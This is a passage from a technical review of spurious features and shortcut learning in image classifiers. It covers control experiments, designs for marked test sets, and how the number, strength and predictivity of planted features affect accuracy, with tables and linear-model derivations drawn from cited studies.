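The fall in accuracy may also depend on the optimizer. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used the artificial data of Qiu and colleagues to compare stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training on small batches, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Networks trained with Adam had higher test accuracy and represented the core feature better. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a pixel to MNIST digits and compared SGD with Muon, an optimizer that learns different features at more equal rates. Muon did better than SGD when the pixel was bright but worse when it was faint.

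Pretraining gives a network some core features before it trains on data containing the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks were more robust, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's results support this. With the strong watermark, the error of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights rose from 7.0 to 48.4 percent, about twice the increase for the pretrained version.

### Gaps in the training data

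A spurious feature can also change how a model treats inputs unlike any in its training set. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) demonstrates this with linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In one case, the correct answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2, which gives no information about how z₂ and z₃ affect the answer.

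Many sets of weights fit this example exactly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in simple linear models. Without s, the solution is a weight of 2 on z₁, with a sum of squares of 4. With s, it is a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, with a sum of squares of 2. Because s depends on z₂ and z₃, the second model is equivalent to one with weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the three core features.

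| Test input | Correct answer | Model without s | Model with s | Model with s, when s is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Using s eliminates the error on the second input and doubles it on the third. (The paper's text reverses these effects, but its general formula agrees with the calculation.) The last column corresponds to a clean test set from which the experimenter has deleted the spurious feature. The model makes an error there even on its training example, because half of its answer came from s.

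In general, let θ and β be the lists of true weights that produce y and s, and let Π be the matrix that keeps only the directions present in the training inputs. The model's weight on s is

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ),

which is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 in the example. This weight depends only on directions that the training data contain, while all the error comes from the others, as long as s keeps its usual relation to z. Using s helps if θ and β are related in a similar way in both, and can hurt if they are not. Khani and Liang prove that making s independent of the label does not settle the matter. Depending on the core features in the test data, removing s can still raise or lower the error.

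They found similar effects in small neural networks trained on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version had an extra input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings. The accuracies are averages over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of people | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
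| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered overall accuracy by one point, but raised it by almost 26 points for people wearing only earrings. If the four groups were equally large, average accuracy would have risen from 73.3 to 77.6 percent. Whether average accuracy rises or falls therefore depends on the mix of groups in the test set. The experiment removed the input from both training and test data, but this also applies when only the training set changes, because a fixed test set still has a particular mix of groups.

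Khani and Liang attribute the effect to having too few training examples. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two versions shrank as the training set grew, because a larger set leaves fewer directions unseen.

### Drops without a spurious feature

Altering an image can also damage the core feature. A Stanford AI Lab summary of this research gives the example of a system that identifies sports, in which obscuring a person's gender in a photograph also obscured the weights and bar that showed which sport it was. A planted mark that covers part of an object could lower accuracy in the same way, even if the mark were unrelated to the label.

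Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, found a large drop in accuracy without any spurious feature. They trained classifiers on generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, changing the proportions of the three classes in some training sets and adding random noise to the pixels in others. They changed only the training data and scored every model on the same 2,000 unmodified test images. For each condition, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and 5,000 training images, a fifth of which they held out for validation. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. Noise levels are standard deviations, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

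| Training set | Accuracy on the fixed test set | Accuracy on held-out images from the same training set |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no noise | 97.67 ± 0.10% | 98.20 ± 0.26% |
| Classes in proportions 70/20/10 | 97.38 ± 0.20% | 98.80 ± 0.26% |
| Balanced, noise 0.05 | 97.58 ± 0.12% | 98.13 ± 0.35% |
| Balanced, noise 0.10 | 95.70 ± 0.87% | 98.00 ± 0.35% |
| Balanced, noise 0.15 | 76.92 ± 13.02% | 98.03 ± 0.42% |

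The networks trained with the strongest noise probably did worse on clean images because they had adapted to noisy ones, and clean images were unlike those they had trained on. The noise was of the same kind in every class, so the networks could not have used it to predict the label. The animals also remained recognizable through the noise, since these networks correctly classified 98 percent of the held-out images from their own training set. The average of 77 percent is a rough estimate, because it comes from only three runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

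Khorasani and colleagues argue from this result that the type of shift matters more than its size. They state in the main text that the noise and the class imbalance had comparable KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. But according to the appendix, they calculated this divergence from the class frequencies alone. It was 0.293 for the strongest imbalance and about 0.0001 for the noise, which does not affect class frequencies. The experiment therefore does not compare shifts of equal size, but it still shows that changing only the training set can lower accuracy by about 20 points when there is no misleading cue to learn.

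### Controls that separate the causes

Three more experiments can narrow down the explanation. The table shows the expected effect on the accuracy drop if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Replace the added feature with a control feature | Train for longer | Retrain the last layer on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network knows the core feature but uses the added one | disappears | may remain | mostly disappears |
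| The network cannot learn the core feature well from these data | disappears | remains | mostly remains |
| The network learns the core feature too slowly | disappears | shrinks | shrinks in part |
| The marks cover useful pixels | remains | remains | mostly remains |
| Images without marks are unfamiliar | remains | remains | probably shrinks |

A *control feature* is a planted feature of the same size and frequency as the added feature, but with no information about the label. The simplest way to make one is to shuffle the marks among the training images, so that every mark occurs equally often in every class. If D_r is the training set with these random marks, the accuracy drop splits into two parts:

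[acc(A, D_0, T) − acc(A, D_r, T)] + [acc(A, D_r, T) − acc(A, D_k, T)].

Part of the fall comes from having marks in the training images at all, and the rest comes from the marks' connection with the label. In the earlier invented example, method A fell from 94 to 80 percent. If it scored 90 percent after training with control features, the marks alone would account for 4 points of the fall and their connection with the label for the other 10. Tsoy and Konstantinov in effect measured only the effect of the connection, because their clean images had random watermarks or backgrounds.

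If accuracy also falls with the control feature, the experimenter can score the same model on test images with random marks. High accuracy would suggest that unmarked images are unfamiliar to the model, as in the noise experiment, while low accuracy would suggest that the marks cover something useful. In small training sets, a control feature may also change how the model treats unseen directions, as Khani and Liang showed for features independent of the label.

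When only some of the training images are marked, a clean test set is much less unfamiliar to the network. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) marked a random 30 percent of the images in each class. It then used three test sets: one with marks that matched the class, one with marks from the opposite class, and one without marks. A network that relies on the marks should be more accurate on the first set than on the second. If the marks only make images look unusual, accuracy should be about the same on both.

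The experimenter can train for longer to test whether the network was just learning slowly. Training on the unmodified set should be extended too, since accuracy may still be rising there. If the drop shrinks, part of it was due to too little training. If it doesn't, slow learning may still have played a role, because the networks Qiu and colleagues trained needed a continuing supply of new examples to recover fully. The learning rate also affects how much a network learns in a given number of steps.

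The experimenter retrains the last layer by freezing the rest of the network and fitting a new last layer on clean examples outside the test set. Qiu and colleagues did this with up to 2,000 balanced examples and tested the result on up to 2,000 others. In the networks trained on products, the last layer's average weight on units that responded to the core feature was 1.6 times its average weight on units that responded to the spurious one. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57. Accuracy on the core feature improved consistently, most strongly early in training.

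The clean examples also give the network information it did not have before. A fair comparison therefore requires using the same examples to retrain the last layer of the network trained on D_0, and measuring the drop in accuracy between the two retrained networks. Any remaining drop suggests that the networks' features differ.

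## Can a method keep its accuracy and still depend on the added feature?

A method can keep its accuracy and still depend on the added feature, because a clean test set doesn't contain that feature and so can't show how the model responds to it. Suppose an experimenter adds a yellow square to the corner of some of the cow photographs in a training set. The trained model might label every image with a square "cow" and classify all other images by the animal in them. On test images without squares, it gives the same answers as a model that ignores squares, so its accuracy doesn't drop, even though it would label a photograph of a horse "cow" if a square were added.

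The accuracy acc(A, D_k, T) depends only on the model's answers to the images in T, so two models that agree on those images have the same accuracy, however much they differ on marked ones. A model can keep its accuracy and still depend on the mark when some training images of the class have no mark, because it still needs the core feature to label them.

### A pattern in a handful of training images

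Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how few training images need an added pattern for a network to depend on it. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. In each dataset they picked a target class, added a pattern to n random training images of that class, and left all labels and all other images unchanged. They varied n from 0 to 5,000 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and from 0 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They trained five networks with different random seeds for each setting and repeated the experiment with a second target class.

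The experiments used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength. Three were random noise over the whole image, the same in every image that received it, with pixel values between 0 and 0.25, 0.5 or 1 (the maximum). The seventh resembled a handwritten 1, to test what happens when a pattern overlaps with the core feature of another class.

Their measure of dependence is the *spurious score*. Let f_c(x) be the probability that a network gives to the target class c for image x, and let x + s be the same image with the pattern. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

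f_c(x + s) − f_c(x) > ε,

where ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for these datasets. An image counts if the pattern raises the probability of the target class from 0.02 to 0.15, even though the network still chooses another label. The score can therefore detect a learned link before it causes any errors.

With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three planted examples for all three datasets and both target classes. One to three images among 50,000 or more can therefore be enough, but this result is for the pattern that networks learned most easily. Yang and colleagues suggest that patterns spread over many pixels are easier to learn than concentrated ones. But their noise patterns also changed the images more than their small marks did, so the effects of spread and strength can't be separated. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between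 the original and altered images was 0.84 to 4.34 for the small marks and 7.72 to 23.20 for the noise patterns. Across the seven patterns, this distance correlated strongly with the average spurious score (0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset).

The results also depended on the network's architecture. Fully connected networks learned the strongest small mark from fewer than 100 examples, and a small convolutional network needed slightly more. ResNets and a VGG-16 hardly learned it.

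Clean accuracy showed almost none of this dependence. Across all patterns, numbers of planted images and seeds, it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 percent on MNIST and between 87.6 and 89.3 percent on CIFAR-10, so the planted images can have changed it by at most 0.7 and 1.7 points, respectively. The range was wider on Fashion-MNIST, from 85.9 to 90.3 percent, with a standard deviation of one point. Even with 5,000 planted images, the target class still had about 1,000 unmarked ones from which the networks could learn the core feature.

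Yang and colleagues also added the pattern to every test image outside the target class and measured accuracy again. Networks trained without planted images lost some accuracy, especially with the strongest noise, so part of the loss does not come from a learned link. Accuracy fell further once the training set contained about 10 to 100 planted images, or roughly 0.02 to 0.2 percent of the set.

Methods with similar clean accuracy can differ in how much they depend on the pattern. Yang and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random noise in the training inputs. At suitable strengths, each lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on test images with the pattern, with little loss of clean accuracy. Neither removed the dependence completely. Deleting the planted images after training and then training for 70 more epochs, as many as in the original training,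 left the spurious scores about the same.

The same paper includes an experiment with natural features, using NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by object and by context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. Yang and colleagues removed all training images with a particular context and then put back a few from a single class. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the resulting set and counted how many test images of *other* classes in that context it assigned to the chosen class. They ran each setting five times. In five of the nine combinations of context and class, putting back ten images was enough to raise the count significantly. With grass and dim light, 100 images were enough for every class they tried. Never seeing the other classes in that context could itself cause errors, but this applied equally to the comparison networks, which were trained with no images from that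 context.

### A patch on automobiles

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, measured dependence by changes in the predicted label. They trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 30 epochs, then continued training with a faint patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the lower right corner of the automobile images. Afterwards they added the patch to 9,000 test images of other classes. *Shortcut sensitivity* is the share of these images for which the predicted label changes:

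S = share of images with f(x with patch) ≠ f(x).

Averaged over five seeds, sensitivity was 0.335 after training with the patch and 0.012 for the clean checkpoint, the state of the network saved before the patch appeared. After that training, the patch alone changed about one prediction in three. It did not do so by hiding part of the object, because it would then have changed the clean checkpoint's predictions too. A faint patch can therefore have a large effect, but 0.335 is not an estimate of the typical effect, because Zhang and colleagues had chosen the strength of the patch partly because it raised sensitivity by at least 0.30 in preliminary runs. A patch half as strong raised sensitivity by only 0.127.

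This network had also lost clean accuracy, recognising only 48.3 percent of unmarked automobiles, compared with about 90 percent before exposure in related runs with the same patch. Unlike the target classes of Yang and colleagues, the automobile class had the patch throughout this stage of training, so the network no longer needed the shape of a car to identify one. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy could easily underestimate this loss, because a drop of about 40 points in one of ten equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 4 points if the other classes stay the same.

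Zhang and colleagues then tested whether counterexamples would weaken the dependence. They continued training with k additional images. About half were images of other classes with the patch and their correct labels, and the rest were automobiles without the patch. A control used the same images and labels, but none of the images had the patch. The table shows the resulting reduction in shortcut sensitivity.

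| Additional images (k) | With marked counterexamples | Same images, unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 |

More images helped only if they broke the link between patch and label. With 50 images, sensitivity fell to about 0.10, still well above the clean checkpoint's 0.012, and the counterexamples did better than the control for all five seeds. Accuracy on clean automobiles rose from 48.3 to 80.5 percent. The marked counterexamples may not explain the whole increase, because the update also contained unmarked automobiles.

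### Four versions of the test set

An experimenter can look for hidden dependence on the added feature by making several versions of the same test images that differ only in how the feature relates to the label.

**Feature absent.** This is the clean test set in its usual form. A high score shows that the model can recognise the core feature, but not that it would ignore the added one. A low score can have any of the causes in the previous section.

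**Feature randomised.** Each image receives a mark chosen at random, whatever its class. A high score shows that the marks neither mislead the model much nor hide much of the object. A low score can have either cause. With K equally likely marks, one for each class, a mark is correct by chance in 1/K of the images, so

randomised accuracy = (1/K) × accuracy with correct marks + (1 − 1/K) × accuracy with wrong marks.

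The same dependence on the marks lowers the score much less with two classes than with ten, because only half of the marks are wrong instead of 90 percent.

When the **feature always points to one class**, every image has the mark of that class, c. This is the natural choice when the experimenter planted only one mark, as Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. The experimenter should leave out images of class c or score them separately, because the mark is correct for them. A high score on the other images shows that this mark has little effect on the predicted labels, but other marks could still have an effect. A low score indicates that the method depends on the mark if the wrong answers are mostly c. If the wrong answers are spread over many classes, the mark probably hides useful parts of the image.

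In the **feature conflicting** condition, every mark points to a wrong class. A high score is the best evidence that the model does not follow the marks, since none of them can help it. A score well below chance is equally strong evidence that it does follow them. Random guessing among ten classes is right about 10 percent of the time, while a model that always follows the marks is never right. Interpreting scores in between also requires measuring the share of answers that match the mark.

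The next table gives invented numbers for three idealised models and ten equally common classes. Each class has its own mark, the marks hide nothing, and the test with a single mark includes all ten classes.

| Model (invented numbers) | Absent | Randomised | Always one class | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Uses the feature only when present | 94% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
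| Has lost the core feature | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

An experimenter needs the clean test set and at least one marked version to tell all three models apart, because the first two score alike on the clean set and the last two score alike on the marked versions.

Trained models usually fall somewhere in between. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned a texture to each CIFAR-10 class and blended these textures into the images, so that the texture matched the object in a share p of the training images. They trained simple classifiers on seven fixed representations of the images, including raw pixels and the features of pretrained networks, and averaged the results over three seeds.

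| p | Accuracy, texture removed | Accuracy, texture conflicting | Answers that match the conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no link) | 65.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 65.7% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 62.7% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 35.6% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Between p = 0.10 and p = 0.50, clean accuracy (accuracy without the texture) fell by 0.2 points, while the share of answers that matched a conflicting texture almost quadrupled. A classifier that ignores texture should choose the texture's class only by chance. At p = 0.10, 43.1 percent of the answers were wrong, and spreading them evenly over nine wrong classes would put 4.8 percent on the texture's class, close to the measured 4.9 percent. At p = 0.50, the same calculation gives 5.5 percent, but the measured share was 18.3 percent. The classifiers at p = 0.50 had kept their clean accuracy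 and still depended on the texture. At p = 1.00, clean accuracy fell steeply as well, and the results come closer to those of a model that has lost the core feature.

Some features cannot be absent. A frontal chest X-ray, for example, is always one of two views, with the beam entering from either the front or the back of the body. Zhang and colleagues selected a training set in which all patients with an enlarged heart had one view and all healthy patients had the other. A pretrained ResNet-18 correctly classified 98.2 percent of the test images that matched this pairing and 39.6 percent of those that reversed it. By the formula above, a randomised test would give about 69 percent, which could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre classifier that had learned nothing misleading. The score on the reversed images is more informative because it is below the 50 percent expected from guessing,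 so the network had learned to use the view, but well above zero, so it did not use the view alone.

### Extra test versions and the training-only design

Marking the test images still fits the design of changing only the training set, provided that each version of the test set is the same for all training conditions. Each version is then another column in the grid from the first section.

Xiao and colleagues did this with image backgrounds. They compared a model trained on random backgrounds with a counterpart that differed only in its training set. The first model led by 17.3 points on test images with random backgrounds, and by 22.3 points when the background always came from a wrong class, where relying on the background does more harm.

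Comparing one model's scores across columns is a test-only comparison, and it needs a baseline. The classifiers of Park and colleagues lost 9.0 points between the texture-free and the conflicting images even at p = 0.10, where texture and label had no link in training. The texture had evidently made the objects harder to recognise. At p = 0.75 the loss was 17.8 points, so only the additional 8.8 points can come from the link. If T_0 is the clean version and T_m a marked one, the general form is

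[acc(A, D_k, T_0) − acc(A, D_k, T_m)] − [acc(A, D_0, T_0) − acc(A, D_0, T_m)].

The second bracket removes the harm the marks do to a model that never trained on them. If the marks are very unlike that model's training data, a better baseline is a model trained with random marks, as in the previous section.

Another way to reduce this problem is to edit both test versions in the same way. Xiao and colleagues cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 96.2 percent on the original images, 82.3 percent with new backgrounds of the same class and 76.3 percent with random ones. Accuracy was therefore 19.9 points lower with random backgrounds than on the originals, but misleading backgrounds don't explain the whole drop, because 13.9 points were already lost when the new background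 matched the class. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the same images and also pairs those that share the same object in the same place and at the same size. An experimenter can then check whether each prediction changes between the two versions, which averages can hide.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses both a test set that changes with the training set and one that stays fixed. Its dataset, cFMNIST, places clothes from Fashion-MNIST on CIFAR-10 backgrounds and adds a misleading cue, which can be a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the item of clothing in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images. The matched test set has the same percentage as the training set, while the randomised test set always has 10 percent, the chance level for ten classes.

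As the link grew stronger, a ResNet-18 became more accurate on the matched test set and less accurate on the randomised one, especially with patches and tints. Only the second result fits the training-only design, because the matched test set also changes, becoming easier for a model that uses the cue. For example, a single model that always predicts the class linked to the patch would score 50, 80 and 95 percent on the three matched sets and 10 percent on the randomised set.

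The two test sets can also rank methods differently. Dembinsky and colleagues compared several training methods that use an outline of the object. The most successful one also trains the network on images that show only the object. It raised accuracy on the randomised test set most clearly for patches and strongly linked backgrounds. Several of the improvements they found on this test set came with lower accuracy on the matched one, where using the cue still helps. Someone choosing a method by matched accuracy could have rejected the one that depended less on the cue.

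They checked this interpretation with two more kinds of test image, one showing only the object and the other only the cue. With patches, the ordinary ResNet-18 was more accurate on the cue alone than on the object alone at all three strengths. With backgrounds and tints, this happened mainly when the link was strong. These images are useful for diagnosis, but they differ more from the training images, so a low score on the object alone may partly reflect the unfamiliar blank background.

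A ready-made test set from another source is a less certain way to expose dependence. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets differed widely in how well they revealed it. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, worked best as a test. But training on it produced a model almost five times more reliant on shortcuts than models trained on two other common datasets, so a dataset's quality for training is a poor guide to its quality for testing. An experimenter who plants the feature knows which test examples contain it and which label it points to, and so doesn't have to rely on a new dataset happening to break the link between feature and label.

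## How should the number of added features be varied?

An experimenter can raise the number of added features, k, to see how this affects accuracy. However, raising k usually also changes other properties of the training set, each of which can affect accuracy by itself.

| Property | Meaning | What can happen to it when k rises |
|---|---|---|
| Share | the fraction of training examples that carry a given feature | falls if each example receives only one of the k features |
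| Predictivity | how often a feature points to the correct label | stays the same for each feature, but can rise for all of them together |
| Strength | how much a feature changes the input | stays the same for each feature, but the total grows |
| Ease of learning | how readily a particular network picks up the feature | can rise or fall, depending on how the features combine |

Here, a feature is one rule that links a mark to the label. With ten classes, the mark could be a small square in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. A second square in another position would be a second feature.

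### A linear example

Suppose that the label y is either +1 or −1 and that the core input equals y. Each of k added inputs equals ay, where a is its strength. A linear model predicts the sign of its score, the weighted sum of the inputs. If w₀ is the weight on the core input and w the weight on each added one, the model fits the training data exactly when

w₀ + kaw = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. As in Khani and Liang's regression example, suppose that training finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares, w₀² + kw². Substituting w₀ = 1 − kaw and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = aw₀, and therefore

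w₀ = 1/(1 + ka²) and w = a/(1 + ka²).

If the added inputs are zero in the test data, the score is y/(1 + ka²). It has the correct sign for every k, so clean accuracy stays at 100 percent however many features the experimenter adds. If the added inputs have the wrong sign in the test data, the score is

y(1 − ka²)/(1 + ka²),

and every prediction is wrong once ka² exceeds 1. The table shows this for features of strength 0.5. The last two columns give the score multiplied by y, so a positive number means a correct prediction.

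| k | ka² | Added inputs zero | Added inputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

On the reversed test data, accuracy is 100 percent up to k = 3 and zero from k = 5, although the scores change smoothly. Accuracy drops abruptly because all examples of a class are identical. Real images differ in how clearly they show the core feature, so the model would start to misclassify them at different values of k.

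These formulas depend on the number of features, k, and their strength, a, only through the total signal, ka². Four features of strength 0.5 therefore have the same effect as one of strength 1. An experimenter who raises k without changing the strength also raises the total signal, so they can't tell which of the two changes made accuracy fall.

### All features in every image, or one in each

In this example, every training input carries all k features. Suppose instead that each one carries a single feature out of the k, and that its other added inputs are zero. An exact fit now requires w₀ + aw = 1 for each feature separately, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is

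w₀ = k/(k + a²) and w = a/(k + a²).

The weight on the core input now rises with k, because a single weight on the core input can fit every example, while fitting them with the added features takes k separate weights. If a test input carries one reversed feature, its score is y(k − a²)/(k + a²). With a strength of a = 2, the prediction is wrong for k = 1 and correct for k = 16.

Hidayat (2026) found this pattern in neural networks in a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Hidayat placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of N photographs, so the photograph alone was enough to identify the label. Hidayat varied N from 1 to 64, doubling it each time. In the conflicting test set, the same photographs appeared behind the wrong digits.

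LeNet, a small convolutional network, reached 37.5 percent accuracy on this test set at N = 4, 71.3 percent at N = 8, and more than 91 percent at N = 32 and above. These are averages over 20 runs, with four random seeds for each of five generated datasets. When N was small, nearly all predictions matched the photograph instead of the digit, but only 26.9 percent did at N = 8. A network trained on the digits without photographs reached about 94 percent, so the digits were clear enough to classify.

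The misleading rule became harder to learn as the number of photographs, N, grew, but each photograph also appeared in a smaller share of the training images. Keeping the number of images per photograph constant would require a larger training set, which would also contain more digits to learn from.

### Pooling weak cues

The added inputs in the linear example always match the training label, so a second one provides no new information about it. The situation is different if each cue is only sometimes right. Suppose that each of k cues points to the correct one of two classes with probability q, independently of the others. For odd k, a majority vote is right with probability

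Σ C(k, j) qʲ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j cues out of k. At q = 0.6, this gives the following results.

| Number of cues | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A single cue predicts the label only weakly, but a hundred of them together predict it almost perfectly if they err independently. If all the cues in an image were right or wrong together, the vote would be right 60 percent of the time for any k.

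Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, built an extreme case with MNIST, where the task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They gave each image a second channel of the same size, in which every pixel was either 0 or 0.1. Each pixel was 0.1 with probability p in one class and 1 − p in the other. One part of the training data had p = 0.55 and another had p = 0.60. The eye can't see this difference between the classes, but a majority vote among the 784 added pixels is right more than 99 percent of the time even at p = 0.55. In the test data p was 0, so every added pixel indicated the wrong class, and accuracy fell to zero.

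However, the test data both reversed the link and strengthened it. At p = 0.55, 55 percent of the pixels point to the correct class and 45 percent to the wrong one, a difference of 10 percentage points. At p = 0.60, the difference is 20 points. In the test data, all pixels point to the wrong class, so their sum misleads the network five to ten times as strongly as it helped during training. Reversing the link without strengthening it would require p = 0.45 or 0.40. The zero shows that the network had learned to combine the pixels, but it overstates the damage a simple reversal would do.

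The same paper has a theoretical result about how this dependence grows. The core input is y, and there are D added inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 and independently matches y with a probability above 1/2 + c/2. The result concerns the *max-margin classifier*, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. If D is large enough, then with high probability

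(length of the list of added weights) / (core weight) ≥ c√D/2.

In the linear example above, the same ratio is exactly a√k. Both ratios grow with the square root of the number of features, and c/2 takes the place of the strength a. The paper's condition for "large enough" appears too weak. Its proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires D to be at least 8 ln(m/δ)/c², where m is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, so halving the cues' advantage over chance quadruples the number needed.

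If there is only one added feature and a single training example has it reversed, an exact fit requires both w₀ + aw = 1 and w₀ − aw = 1, so w must be zero and the solution ignores the feature. With many independent features, every example may contain some that point the wrong way, and each feature does so in thousands of examples, but the sum of the features is misleading in very few.

### When more features do less harm

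The worst case is test data in which all the added features are wrong at once. If each feature is right or wrong independently, the right ones can offset the wrong ones. In the linear example with all features in every input, suppose the total signal ka² is 3 and each added feature has a random sign in the test data. The prediction is then wrong only if fewer than a third of the added features point to the correct label.

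| k, with ka² = 3 | Errors, all features reversed | Errors, each feature random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 31% |
| 16 | 100% | 11% |
| 64 | 100% | 0.4% |

The conflicting test data show no difference between one strong feature and 64 weak ones, while the randomised data show a very large one. Each test set corresponds to a different assumption about how the links between features and labels will break, so neither is a better test in general.

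*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar idea for ensembles, which combine several models. In its example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels with brown fur, and a test photograph shows a brown dog on grass. A model that uses shape and background scores dog at 0.4, cow at 0.6 and camel at 0. Another uses shape and fur and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but the ensemble averages their scores to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and correctly chooses dog. The theory assumes that each spurious feature's link to the label breaks independently with a certain probability. It covers models that use more of the features already in the training data, so it does not imply that planting extra features is harmless.

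In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provided more direct evidence by planting combinations of features in ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They trained models on five versions: objects alone, objects with backgrounds, objects with watermarks, objects with both, and objects with backgrounds and two kinds of watermark. They then tested the models on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

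Training on objects alone gave the best results overall, and training with only a background added gave the worst. Adding one or two watermarks to images with backgrounds raised accuracy, but not to the level reached with a watermark alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model relied less on backgrounds when it could also use watermarks.

The linear example cannot reproduce this result. In that example, the ratio of each added weight to the core weight is always a, whatever other features are present, so an extra feature never reduces the model's dependence on the first one relative to the core. Features in a deep network may compete in a way that this example leaves out. In practice, the effect of going from one feature to two depends on which feature comes first.

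### Changing how well a feature predicts the label

An experimenter can fix k at 1 and vary how often the feature matches the label. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* varied this match rate from 52 to 80 percent in steps of four percentage points. Each training image had a coloured square on its border, and at 52 percent the colour was almost useless for telling the two classes apart. The paper used ResNet-18s, with ten runs at each match rate.

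As the link grew stronger, performance fell steadily on test images whose squares had misleading colours. Even weak links reduced performance, with the decline already visible between 52 and 60 percent. Performance on test images without squares stayed nearly flat. In the main experiment, the fitted line for misleading squares was about nine times as steep as the line for absent ones. This agrees with the linear example, in which the feature reduces performance only when it is present and wrong. However, the experiment covered only moderately strong links. Other experiments in this area found that clean accuracy collapsed when a feature was present in every image and always matched the label.

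*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) plants a feature in text data and varies its correlation with the label. The correlation setting is 0.70 in one part of the training data and 0.90 in another, and the correlation is reversed in the test data. The paper also distinguishes correlations by their origin, such as those that arise because the label generates the feature and those created by the selection of examples.

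Changing how strongly the added feature correlates with the label normally also changes which images carry the feature. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this by copying images. They started with a control set in which the feature was unrelated to the label, then duplicated the images where it matched the label until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Networks trained on the second set depended more on the feature, in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although it contained no new images. Frequency alone can matter, even though duplicates leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, because training stops long before a network reaches that solution. In the linear models they analysed, the influence of the feature relative to the core features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

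Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive a formula that shows how share and strength combine. They consider a linear network trained with squared error on data that form clusters around different centres, each cluster sharing a feature. If the centres lie in perpendicular directions, the network's response at the centre of a cluster has the size

πm²/(V + πm²),

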